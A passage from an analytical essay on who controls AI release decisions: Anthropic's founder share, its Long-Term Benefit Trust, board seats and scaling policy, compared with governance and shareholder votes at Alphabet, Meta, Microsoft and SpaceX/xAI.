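Seven people share the power, so it depends less on any one person than at companies where one founder has a majority. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, where Elon Musk has concentrated power in himself. A chief executive who wanted to rush out a model against his co-founders' advice could not count on the Class F share. But the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have worked closely since, so they may disagree less often than seven strangers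 would. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group for years.

### Who elects the seven directors

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, went through the charter that was in force on 7 October 2026, six weeks before the listing. At that time ordinary shareholders, holders of preferred stock (a class that venture investors usually buy) and the trust each elected some of the directors. Since the listing, the founders and the public vote together for the seats that the trust does not fill.

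| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The trust, which needs further approval for one of the seats |
| Two | Common shareholders: Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | The general vote, in which the founders have 50.1% |
| One | Voting preferred shareholders: Yasmin Razavi | The general vote, in which the founders have 50.1% |

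As long as the founders agree, they can choose all three directors elected by the general vote. If Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks and every outside shareholder objected, those shareholders together still could not replace a single director. No other developer that has sold shares to the public combines a founders' majority with a board majority chosen by people who have no stake in the company.

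The trust has four of the seven board seats, but it loses its majority if one of them is vacant. This happened in October, when the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so a delay in filling the trust's vacancy could give him the deciding vote. Sharma notes that the new charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats. If the trust could not get that approval, it would again have only three directors, and Amodei would again have the deciding vote if Anthropic kept the old rule on ties.

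Investors used to have more power over the board. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes a plan for the trust to elect three of five directors. Three of five is 60%, just below the threshold, and four of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors would have needed the support of another director or the investors' representative to make these decisions. A secret agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned safety. By October 2026 the rule was no longer in the charter, though loops thought a private agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

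### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date and would end only if five of the seven founders left the Founder LLC. IBTimes Australia reports that once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The process takes about a year and a half.

Before then, if four founders left and the remaining three still decided by majority, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote. They might own only a few percent of the company between them.

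Once the share ends, Class A holders will decide the general vote on their own. Anthropic plans to stagger its board at that point. KSL does not specify whether this would apply to all seven directors or only to the three whom shareholders elect. If it applies to the three, investors would need three annual meetings to fill those seats. If it applies to all seven, the trust's directors would have staggered terms too, but this would hardly weaken the trust, which can generally remove the directors it has elected before their terms end.

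Under either version, investors can win at most three of the seven seats while the trust exists. The staggered board would slow a challenge that could not win control. It would mainly preserve experience among the three directors and prevent angry investors from replacing all of them at a single meeting. Investors who wanted to control Anthropic's releases would have to end the trust or persuade the trustees to elect different directors.

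### How the trust works

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means the trustees manage it to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people. A family trust, by contrast, usually has beneficiaries, such as the founder's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Anthropic says it wanted trustees independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. To give them influence, it created the Class T stock when it completed its Series C fundraising round.

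The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees in July 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic planned to add a fifth. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees.

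Short terms let the trustees replace a colleague who neglects the work, but they also make it easy to drop one who annoys the others by demanding more evidence about a model. Investors have no vote in either case. Management has some influence over who joins because the company has a right to be consulted, but it cannot impose its own candidate.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation. This gives them a chance to object before the directors act, but not a veto. If the directors went ahead anyway, the trustees could replace those they had elected. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks.

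### Who can end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the design experimental and said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would increase as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. The company expected to need fewer changes as it gained experience, but it also expected the risks of getting a change wrong to grow.

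According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the listing allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary common stock only if the trust agreed and a supermajority of several share classes approved. Any power to dissolve the trust against its will therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus 19 days after loops made this point.

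The founders' new share has changed who is likely to use the override. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors are in a much weaker position wherever the founders' votes count. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the trust required two-thirds of the general vote. Outsiders could not reach that with their 49.9%, while the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes.

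If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given legal form to the kind of alliance between chief executive and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If Anthropic's founders and employees disagreed with the trustees over a release, they could try to win a vote instead of threatening to leave. That might prevent a crisis like OpenAI's, but it would also remove the trustees' protection just when the trustees and management disagreed.

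Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter warned that mission guardians can harm both investors and the mission, and they see investors' power to end Anthropic's trust as an advantage. Trustees who know that stockholders can remove their powers have a reason to compromise and to avoid gambling with the whole company. Investors may also be more willing to supply capital if they have some protection from reckless trustees. But the same power can discourage trustees from supporting an expensive delay they believe is necessary. A high threshold for ending the trust reduces this problem, because a few impatient shareholders could not punish trustees for one decision.

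The founders' share weakens Fried and Reiter's case for the override, which depends on investors being able to use it when trustees go too far. If founders and employees control the override, investors can rely on it only when those insiders agree with them. Insiders own a lot of stock and would probably want to save the company from a ruinous decision, so investors still have some protection. The public has less protection if the trustees are right and the insiders go too far.

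### Who can enforce the trust

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so somebody else must be able to hold them to its terms. The trust agreement gives this right to the voting trustees, Anthropic, the holder of the Class F share and some outside shareholders. Sharma explains that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a continuous year. This excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares owned by trustees. The investors must also keep their stake above 10% until the case ends.

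Few investors could reach the 10% threshold without forming a large group. A 10% stake would have cost about $150 billion at the listing price if all the company's shares counted, and less if non-voting Class N shares are excluded. Anyone who first bought shares on 19 November 2026 must wait until 19 November 2027 to meet the one-year requirement. Proxy access usually requires a 3% stake held for three years, and it lets a shareholder nominate a director, which Anthropic's enforcement right does not.

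The requirement to keep the stake creates a further problem for investors who fear an accident, because they have the most reason to reduce their exposure but must keep their money at risk for the length of the lawsuit. Suppose a pension fund joins a group with 10.2% of the votes and sues because it thinks the trustees are ignoring a dangerous model. If the fund gets more worried and sells shares carrying 0.3% of the votes, the group falls below 10% and can no longer enforce the agreement.

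The high threshold for suing protects the trustees from harassment. If anyone with a few shares could sue, a hedge fund might use litigation to punish the trust for a delay. Anthropic's choice therefore makes sense if the main danger is investor pressure, but less so if the trustees become too friendly with management. The company and the founders would have little reason to sue over that, and members of the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, have no right to enforce the trust.

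### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's executives normally decide whether to release a model. Before each release, according to Sharma, the Frontier Red Team studies capabilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it out of general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company should do.

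Having two people decide is a check only if the second is willing to disagree with the first. In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. His stake is about as large as Amodei's, according to Financial Express, so the второй signatory also has a financial interest in the launch. It would be unfair to assume that either man would put the share price first, since both helped to found a company devoted to AI safety and have pledged most of their equity to charity.

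Suppose testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards and ask for six more weeks. If both executives agree, Anthropic delays the model, and no shareholder vote can reverse the decision. If both think the existing safeguards are good enough, the policy allows them to go ahead without a board or trust vote. The directors could still order them to wait, but someone would have to alert the board in time.

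However, if the executives rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much the same danger, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. For example, a Claude model might be able to help an amateur find serious software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's filters might stop only some of these requests. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Amodei might argue that releasing Claude would add little to the risk, but he could not proceed on that basis if either body refused to approve the report.

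This gives the trustees a real vote, and their role under the rule is sensible. The comparison with rivals is the argument most open to abuse, because each company can use the others' releases to justify its own. Once Anthropic releases its model, another developer can cite Claude to justify releasing a third. Each release may seem to add little risk, even though the total becomes large. But withholding a model protects nobody if people can get the same help elsewhere, and trustees without a stake in Anthropic are well placed to judge whether they can.

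The executives can influence whether the vote takes place. If they write that their own safeguards make the model acceptably safe, and mention competitors only in passing, the report may no longer depend "heavily" on the comparison. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals and how it would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. He proposes that any override be recorded before the release, with the reasons and the name of the person who made it, and that executives who bypass a safeguard face clear consequences. A simpler remedy for the wording problem would be to send every Risk Report to the trustees and let them decide whether it needs their approval.

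### The 2026 rewrite of the safety policy

Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in February 2026, nine months before it sold shares to the public. The earlier version committed the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

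The old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop if it had trained a model whose dangers it could not control. Under the new policy, executives first have to consider how close Anthropic's rivals are. Anthropic may continue if another company is about to build something equally capable.

The old promise carried a much larger financial risk than an ordinary delay, because a pause that lasted until someone solved a difficult research problem might never end. Investors therefore had good reason to welcome the change, but this does not show that they asked for it, and competition could have led to the same decision. According to Mowshowitz, the only step towards a slower pace that Anthropic has promised to take alone is to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

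*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, points out that Anthropic tried to bind itself while it was still privately owned. The company abandoned that promise before it had public shareholders, so they cannot be responsible for the decision. The essay considers whether the scaling policy, customers, computing partners, public shareholders or the trust could still delay the next training run. It rules out all but the trust because the others either can no longer stop a run or never could.

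That conclusion may be too harsh on the policy, which still requires Anthropic to write down its reasoning and, in some cases, to obtain two approvals. But a company can rewrite a policy far more easily than its charter. The version in force before the rewrite required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees could object. They either accepted the argument for dropping the pledge or failed to stop the change. OpenAI, by contrast, must notify two attorneys general before changing its safety committee's authority.

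### The board's two relevant committees

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which Sharma describes as helping to oversee the safety and security of the company's models. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can halt a release by itself. If members of Anthropic's committee wanted to stop a model that Amodei wanted to release, they could take the matter to the full board. With all seven seats filled, four votes would be enough, and the trust's four directors could provide them without the founders.

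The committee can also be useful without a formal power to halt releases. It can ask the testers what they left out, call in the Responsible Scaling Officer and warn the other directors before a launch date becomes hard to move. This depends on whether its members receive the evidence early enough and understand it.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the nominations and governance committee under the exemption for controlled companies. Anthropic said it would use the exemption only for this committee, IBTimes Australia reports.

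Nominating committees usually propose candidates for the board, but her seat matters less for elections at Anthropic because the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders can already determine who fills the other three. She may have more influence over routine governance. At many companies the nominating committee also recommends which directors serve on other committees, so she could help decide who joins the safety and risk committee. A president responsible for the company's commercial success should not have much say in that choice. Anthropic could easily solve the problem by leaving those appointments to the directors elected by the trust.

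### Is the trust powerless?

A 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The criticism was reasonable at the time, because Anthropic was asking the public to rely on a safeguard while keeping the terms for removing it private.

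The complaint about secrecy has been resolved by the October 2026 filing, since investors, journalists and critics can now read the charter and the trust agreement. Under those documents, the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, which in 2024 was still a promise. Public shareholders cannot take these seats away in an ordinary election. To that extent the trust has real power, and the founders' share makes that power harder for investors to challenge.

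Critics are still right that others can overrule the trust, but in 2024 they worried mainly about stockholders in general. Since the listing, the trustees have had more reason to worry about the founders and employees. This change helps if the danger comes from fund managers who want faster growth, but not if Anthropic's own leaders become too eager to release a model, perhaps because they fear losing to a rival.

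Anthropic has at least told investors that its structure may cost them money. The Straits Times reports that the company warned its decisions could conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit reports that it also said it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Anyone who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim that a safety delay broke a promise. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

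He also describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support that description. Bernanke is an economist, Shah has worked in global health, Fontaine in national security and Cuéllar in law and international affairs. They may be very good at choosing directors and noticing when executives avoid a question. They would need outside help to judge whether a cyber evaluation was thorough enough, and since April 2026 they have been able to request an external review. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, could have brought more of that knowledge to the trust.

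Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. Much of the experiment depends on the character of a few trustees. They hold no shares that could lose value if they support a delay, but they also gain nothing personally by starting a fight with the founders. The trustees work with the company's leaders, get much of their information from them and consult them about new trustees. A trustee could meet all the agreement's requirements without ever pressing an uncomfortable question.

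The Financial Times has reported that the trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If the report is correct, they took an interest in an important release and argued for caution, which is more than the 2024 critics could see them doing. The report is weaker evidence that they could have stopped a wider release, because Anthropic's executives may have wanted to restrict Mythos anyway. If the executives had insisted on releasing it to everyone, the trustees would have needed the support of the directors they had elected, unless the case for release relied on the risks of rivals' models.

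## Internal review and shareholder proposals at Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX are ordinary for-profit companies that develop AI. None has a foundation or trust that appoints directors to serve a mission. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders there cannot vote out the board, whether they think a safety review is too slow or too hasty. Microsoft has no dominant shareholder.

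Alphabet can also absorb a delay more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its 2025 revenue was $402.8 billion, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The $7.9 billion that a 90-day delay might cost Anthropic would be about 2% of that. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion in cash, more than the $91.4 billion it spent on data centres and other capital projects, so it could keep building without a new funding round.

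### Google

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). If they vote together, they can elect every director and remove any director without showing misconduct.

The stock market can still influence Google's managers through their pay. Senior executives receive most of their pay in shares, and some awards grow if Alphabet's shares do much better than those of other large American companies. An executive who agrees to a six-week delay may therefore lose money, even though no outside shareholder can threaten their job.

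Shareholders have been asking Alphabet's board for closer oversight of AI since at least 2023. At that time, the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw most major risks, including those to civil and human rights. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) expressed doubt that the committee could also handle privacy, content and AI, and called for a separate one. The alliance's *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) asked Alphabet to add AI to the existing committee's charter.

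Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, so the first request partly succeeded. But the committee's charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, does not mention AI. According to SHARE, a Canadian group that organises shareholder campaigns, the board also removed civil and human rights from its audit committee's responsibilities that month. The new committee has the same three members as the audit committee.

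Alphabet says that its full board oversees AI and that the new committee helps with AI risks "as needed". But under its charter, the committee is not responsible for any risk that the board oversees directly, so it is unclear whether the committee has to examine AI at all.

The committee could still be useful in a dispute over a release. Managers responsible for risk may contact it at any time, and it can question employees, inspect records and hire its own experts at Alphabet's expense. If it thought a Gemini model needed more testing, it could take the matter to the full board. Its charter does not give it the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

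Most safety review happens below board level. Google's staff test models before launch, and one team that looks for harmful content ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research also take part. Alphabet describes AI review as part of its general risk management, under internal committees that include senior managers.

Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework for the most dangerous capabilities. Under the February 2025 version, a model that had reached a danger threshold could go on general release only after the "appropriate" corporate governance body accepted a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies were internal councils, so the people who sign off work for the company that wants to launch the model.

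Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. One option they pursued was a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month.

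An independent DeepMind might have been able to reject a launch date that Google wanted, but it would still have needed Google's money and computers. OpenAI's directors had full legal control of their company in 2023 and gave way within days because they could not run it without staff and capital. DeepMind's leaders could have ended up in the same position.

### Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds about 61% of the votes. Meta's board has an Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, but Zuckerberg can replace its members at the next annual meeting. Under Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, staff assess the risks that remain once safeguards are in place. A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the release.

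Zuckerberg's control of Meta lets him hold back a model against investors' wishes or launch one against his testers' advice. Directors who objected would depend on him to keep their seats.

Microsoft gives every share one vote, so large funds could in principle replace the directors over a release decision. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI. The sponsors of a 2026 proposal at Alphabet wanted the company to assign AI to a board committee, and they cited Microsoft as a company that had done so.

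Under Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, staff send a model's test results and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance. Those executives, or people they appoint, decide whether to approve the release. A board committee that receives regular reports on AI policy may never see the results for an individual model.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of Grok, on 2 February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). SpaceX began selling shares to the public in June. Elon Musk kept control through his shareholding, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Before the public offering, he owned 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten.

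As a second safeguard for Musk, Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many American pension funds, objected to this in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter it sent to SpaceX days before the listing. Anthropic also has a class of shares that elects most of the board, but it gave that right to trustees with no financial stake, while SpaceX gave it to Musk, its chief executive.

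As a controlled company, SpaceX is not required to have a majority of independent directors on its board or fully independent committees for nominations and pay. It said in its prospectus that it would use these exemptions. Musk is chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, and only Class B holders can remove him.

If xAI's testers wanted six more weeks to test the next Grok model and Musk refused, the directors could vote for a delay, but he could replace them. In August 2025, before the merger, xAI published a risk management framework that included plans to make individual employees responsible for particular risks, but those employees would also need Musk's support.

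Musk's pay also gives him reasons to expand quickly. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (2026) describes an award of 300 million shares that depends on SpaceX's market value and on building data centres in space with 100 terawatts of capacity. Another billion shares depend on market value and a colony of a million people on Mars. Musk can already vote all these shares. The targets are so distant that delaying one AI model would hardly affect whether he meets them, but they reward growth and include no condition about AI safety.

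SpaceX's conflict-of-interest rules let Musk take some business opportunities to his other companies without offering them to SpaceX. SpaceX already works with one of those companies, Tesla, on a project called Macrohard. If Musk moved a risky AI project to another of his companies, SpaceX's directors would have no authority over it.

### Suing SpaceX or filing a proposal

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* cites the law professor Ann Lipton, who says Texas shields directors and officers from liability unless a shareholder can show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Carelessness alone would not be enough, so a director who approved a model without reading the test results might not be liable.

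Texas also lets companies restrict derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, only investors with at least 3% of the shares can bring one. Other claims go to the Texas Business Court or, if that court cannot hear them, to private arbitration. Shareholders give up the right to a jury trial and to class actions, in which many investors with small losses sue together.

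The ban on class actions probably matters most. If SpaceX misled investors about Grok's safety tests and a small shareholder lost $5,000 when the truth came out, lawyers and experts would cost her far more than she could recover. In a class action, 100,000 shareholders with the same loss could share the costs of a $500 million claim, but SpaceX's rules require each to proceed alone. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) notes that SpaceX's arbitration rules otherwise reproduce much of an ordinary securities case.

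The SEC had recently changed its policy to let companies go public with compulsory arbitration, and SpaceX was the first large company to do so. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that its rules could discourage lawsuits, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that arbitration also takes away the right of appeal.

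SpaceX has also adopted Texas's limits on shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that shareholders put on the ballot at the annual meeting. According to the Council of Institutional Investors, a shareholder making a proposal must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and ask the holders of 67% of the votes for support. Under the Texas statute, a holding worth $1 million also qualifies, so a medium-sized pension fund could meet the ownership test. The 67% requirement is harder to meet because Musk holds so many votes that a shareholder would have to ask him for support.

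The Council wanted one vote per share or, failing that, an end to the ten-vote shares within seven years. SpaceX's investors accepted much weaker rights, perhaps because they expected large returns under Musk.

xAI had once promised more. During its year or so as a benefit corporation, its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment", as the Future of Life Institute recounts. After dropping that status in May 2024, it went on claiming it in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its own mission.

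Nevada requires benefit corporations to report each year on their public benefit, so the change removed a source of information about xAI. It probably made little difference to who could stop a release, since benefit corporation status gives no one the power to overrule an owner with most of the votes.

### Who can file a proposal, and how companies exclude one

At most listed American companies, a shareholder can file a proposal with a far smaller stake than proxy access requires. Under the SEC's rules for the 2026 season, a shareholder needed at least $2,000 in shares held for three years, $15,000 held for two years, or $25,000 held for one year. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

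Companies can leave some shareholder proposals off the ballot. They often argue that a proposal concerns ordinary business, which the rules leave to management, or that they have already implemented it. Alphabet could probably exclude a demand for six more weeks of tests on a particular Gemini model as ordinary business. A request for a report on how the board oversees such tests would have a better chance of reaching the ballot.

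Before excluding a shareholder proposal, companies used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that the staff would not object, a step called a no-action request. In February 2025 the staff withdrew guidance that had made it harder to exclude proposals on broad social issues. In November they announced that they would stop reviewing most no-action requests for the coming proxy season. Companies still had to notify the SEC, but they could largely decide for themselves what to exclude. A shareholder who disagreed could go to court, though few people with $2,000 in shares would.

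Amazon's record suggests that the change mattered. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. The SEC's staff agreed in five cases, sponsors withdrew three proposals and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot. Some of the seven may have deserved exclusion, but Amazon no longer had to persuade the SEC's staff. Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal each year, and Meta tried to exclude none in 2026.

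### Why a majority of outside votes can lose

Founders can defeat any proposal at Alphabet or Meta by themselves. At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on each proposal. Page and Brin hold 7.48 billion votes, or 60% of that total, so a proposal they opposed could get at most 40%.

A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1%. If both founders voted all their shares against it, then about

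3.85 / (12.37 − 7.48) ≈ 79%

of the remaining votes were in favour. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gets 96% by removing every Class B share, including those of early investors and other insiders. That figure assumes that all Class B holders voted with the board, so it is an upper limit. Glass Lewis concludes that most independent shareholders at Meta backed a similar proposal, which won 26.5% of the total vote there.

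The founders' votes can also keep a defeated proposal from coming back. The SEC's rules let a company exclude a proposal that has had two recent votes if it won less than 15% the second time. A request for a report on the data that Alphabet uses for AI won 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal will be eligible again in 2027, but Alphabet could exclude it under the 15% threshold. Without the founders' votes, the proposal would have won about 31%, well above that threshold.

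### Votes on AI proposals, 2024 to 2026

Shareholder support for AI proposals has fallen, at least as companies count the votes. Glass Lewis calculates that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. More of the proposals concerned water and energy over this period, so the fall does not mean that the same investors changed their minds about the same question.

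The table gives the results for individual proposals. A dash means that there was no vote or that no comparable figure is available.

| Company and subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: data used for AI | – | 12.3% | 12.2% | about 31% |
| Meta: data used for AI | – | 9.9% | 10.2% | about 26% |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | Rejected | – | 9.3% | about 23% |
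| Alphabet: AI oversight in a committee's charter | Rejected | – | 3.7% | about 9% |
| Alphabet: water use and AI | – | – | 1.5% | about 4% |
| Alphabet: bias in generative AI | – | 0.5% | – | – |
| Alphabet: climate goals and data centres | – | 8.2% | 7.3% | about 19% |
| Meta: climate goals and data centres | – | – | 6.9% | about 18% |
| Amazon: climate goals and data centres | – | 20.1% | 18.4% | No founder majority |
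| Amazon: advisory council of workers on AI | – | – | 0.001% | No founder majority |

The estimates for Alphabet use the same calculation as the one for equal voting. Those for Meta assume that every share was voted and that the founder opposed each proposal, so the data proposal won 10.2 of the 39.2 percentage points of the vote he did not control. If some outside shareholders did not vote, support among those who did was higher. Microsoft is missing because it usually holds its shareholder meeting in December, outside the season Glass Lewis covers.

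The figure for bias comes from PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google Inc*, which describes a request for a report on religious and political bias. Alphabet's shareholders also rejected a proposal on AI and human rights in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025).

None of the proposals called for a longer safety review before a release. The data proposal requested a report on risks to the company and "to public welfare". The misinformation proposal came closer, requesting that the board commission an outside assessment of what else Google could do to limit false information. Alphabet replied that it already tested its models before launch and that Gemini 3 had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model.

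The proposal most directly about board oversight came from the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, which wanted Alphabet's audit committee to oversee AI formally. Only about 9% of votes outside the founders' control supported it. Glass Lewis thinks investors will not override a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Investors may also have worried about overloading the audit committee, which met 13 times in 2025. Some who voted against the proposal may have wanted better oversight of AI, but not from that committee.

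### Should diversified investors want more caution?

A pension fund that owns a small part of almost every listed company has a financial reason to want careful safety reviews. If a model helps criminals shut down banks, hospitals and factories, the fund loses money on its bank and factory shares as well as on the developer. The sponsors of the 2024 proposal at Alphabet made the related argument that better oversight of AI would benefit their investment portfolios.

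Suppose a delay costs the developer *C* and lowers the probability of a serious accident by *p*. The accident would cost the developer *D* and all other listed companies *E*. A shareholder who owns only the developer gains from the delay if

*pD* > *C*,

while one who owns the same fraction of every company gains if

*p*(*D* + *E*) > *C*.

If the delay costs $4 billion and an accident would cost the developer $200 billion, the first shareholder should want the delay only if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than 2 percentage points. If the accident would also cost other companies $1 trillion, the diversified investor should want the delay if it lowers that probability by more than a third of a percentage point. These numbers are invented, but the diversified investor's threshold is always lower if an accident harms other companies and the delay does not.

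A delay may also cost a diversified investor less. If customers switch from Google to Microsoft because Gemini is delayed, a fund that owns both recovers some of its loss on Google.

But delays can also harm the rest of the portfolio. Banks and factories would have to wait for a model they might use to cut costs or defend against attacks. If a rival released something equally dangerous in the meantime, the delay would reduce the risk very little. Diversified investors should therefore care more about industry-wide safety standards than about one company's launch date.

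Fund managers also have weaker incentives than their clients. Suppose an index fund manager charges 0.05% a year and spends $2 million investigating safety reviews. If this raises the value of its clients' holdings by $1 billion, the manager earns an extra $500,000 a year in fees, and competitors that hold the same shares benefit without paying anything. Some harm would also fall on people who own no shares, and even a perfectly diversified fund has no financial reason to count it.

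### How large funds voted

The vote totals at Alphabet put some limits on how large fund managers could have voted. BlackRock last reported voting power over 321 million Class A shares, and Vanguard's funds held about 494 million. The water proposal received 185 million votes in favour, so BlackRock cannot have voted all its shares for it. The proposal on board oversight of AI received 461 million, fewer than the 815 million the two groups held together, so they cannot both have voted all their shares for it. Each could still have voted more than half of its shares in favour.

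Both managers reported these holdings in early 2024, so the numbers may have changed by the meeting. The method also cannot rule out that they supported the proposals on data and misinformation, which received 1.51 billion and 1.15 billion votes. Even on those two proposals, most votes outside the founders' control were cast against or counted as abstentions.

Large funds sometimes vote against Alphabet's board. The proposal for equal voting could hardly have won 3.85 billion votes without broad support from institutional investors. These investors seem willing to oppose management over their own voting rights but much less willing to do so over AI. This counts against the idea that diversified investors already push developers towards caution, though it does not refute the argument that investors should do so.

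Most of the sponsors were much smaller investors that own few shares. A Canadian church pension plan filed the oversight proposal at Alphabet, and Vancity, a Canadian investment manager, filed the one on misinformation. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative American group, filed the more popular proposal on data. Concern about AI therefore comes from investors with very different politics.

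Large funds may also raise safety concerns in private. Alphabet says it meets institutional shareholders throughout the year and passes their views to the board. A fund that got a promise of better testing in such a meeting would have less reason to support a public proposal. But at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the fund would have to persuade people who could refuse without risking their board seats.

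## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue the directors. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, gives directors wide freedom to delay a release and nearly as much to approve one. The common claim that directors must maximise profit, and so would break the law by delaying a profitable model for extra safety tests, is mostly wrong.

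### Must directors maximise profit?

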